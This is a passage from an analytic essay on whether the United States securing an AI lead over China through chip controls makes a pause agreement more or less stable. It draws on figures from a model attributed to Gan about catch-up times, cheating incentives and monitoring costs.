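Some people argue that the United States should first secure its lead over China, because that would make both restraint and negotiation safer. Amodei made a version of this argument at Davos when he said that he and Hassabis could work things out if America stopped selling chips to China. Gan's model partly supports it. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection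 of methods, lengthens it to 14.9.

The opposing argument is that seeking a lead makes agreement less likely. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, each country needs evidence that the other is willing to stop, and new controls days before a summit suggest the opposite. Controls that push China to make its own chips could also make a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would have fewer foreign sales records to check against Chinese declarations.

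Gan's model gives another reason for doubt, because a lead can give the follower less reason to sign an agreement, even though it gives the leader more time to respond. The main example assumes that each country would get half the control over the future if they raced. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would have less to gain from a pause and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would last until month 2.9.

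A pause agreement can start with a shorter lead if monitoring costs less. Suppose the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power and relies entirely on its own research. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, an agreement can start only if the leader is at least 4.9 months ahead, which is more than Raschka's estimate of the current gap. At half that cost, the same formula gives a minimum lead of about two months.
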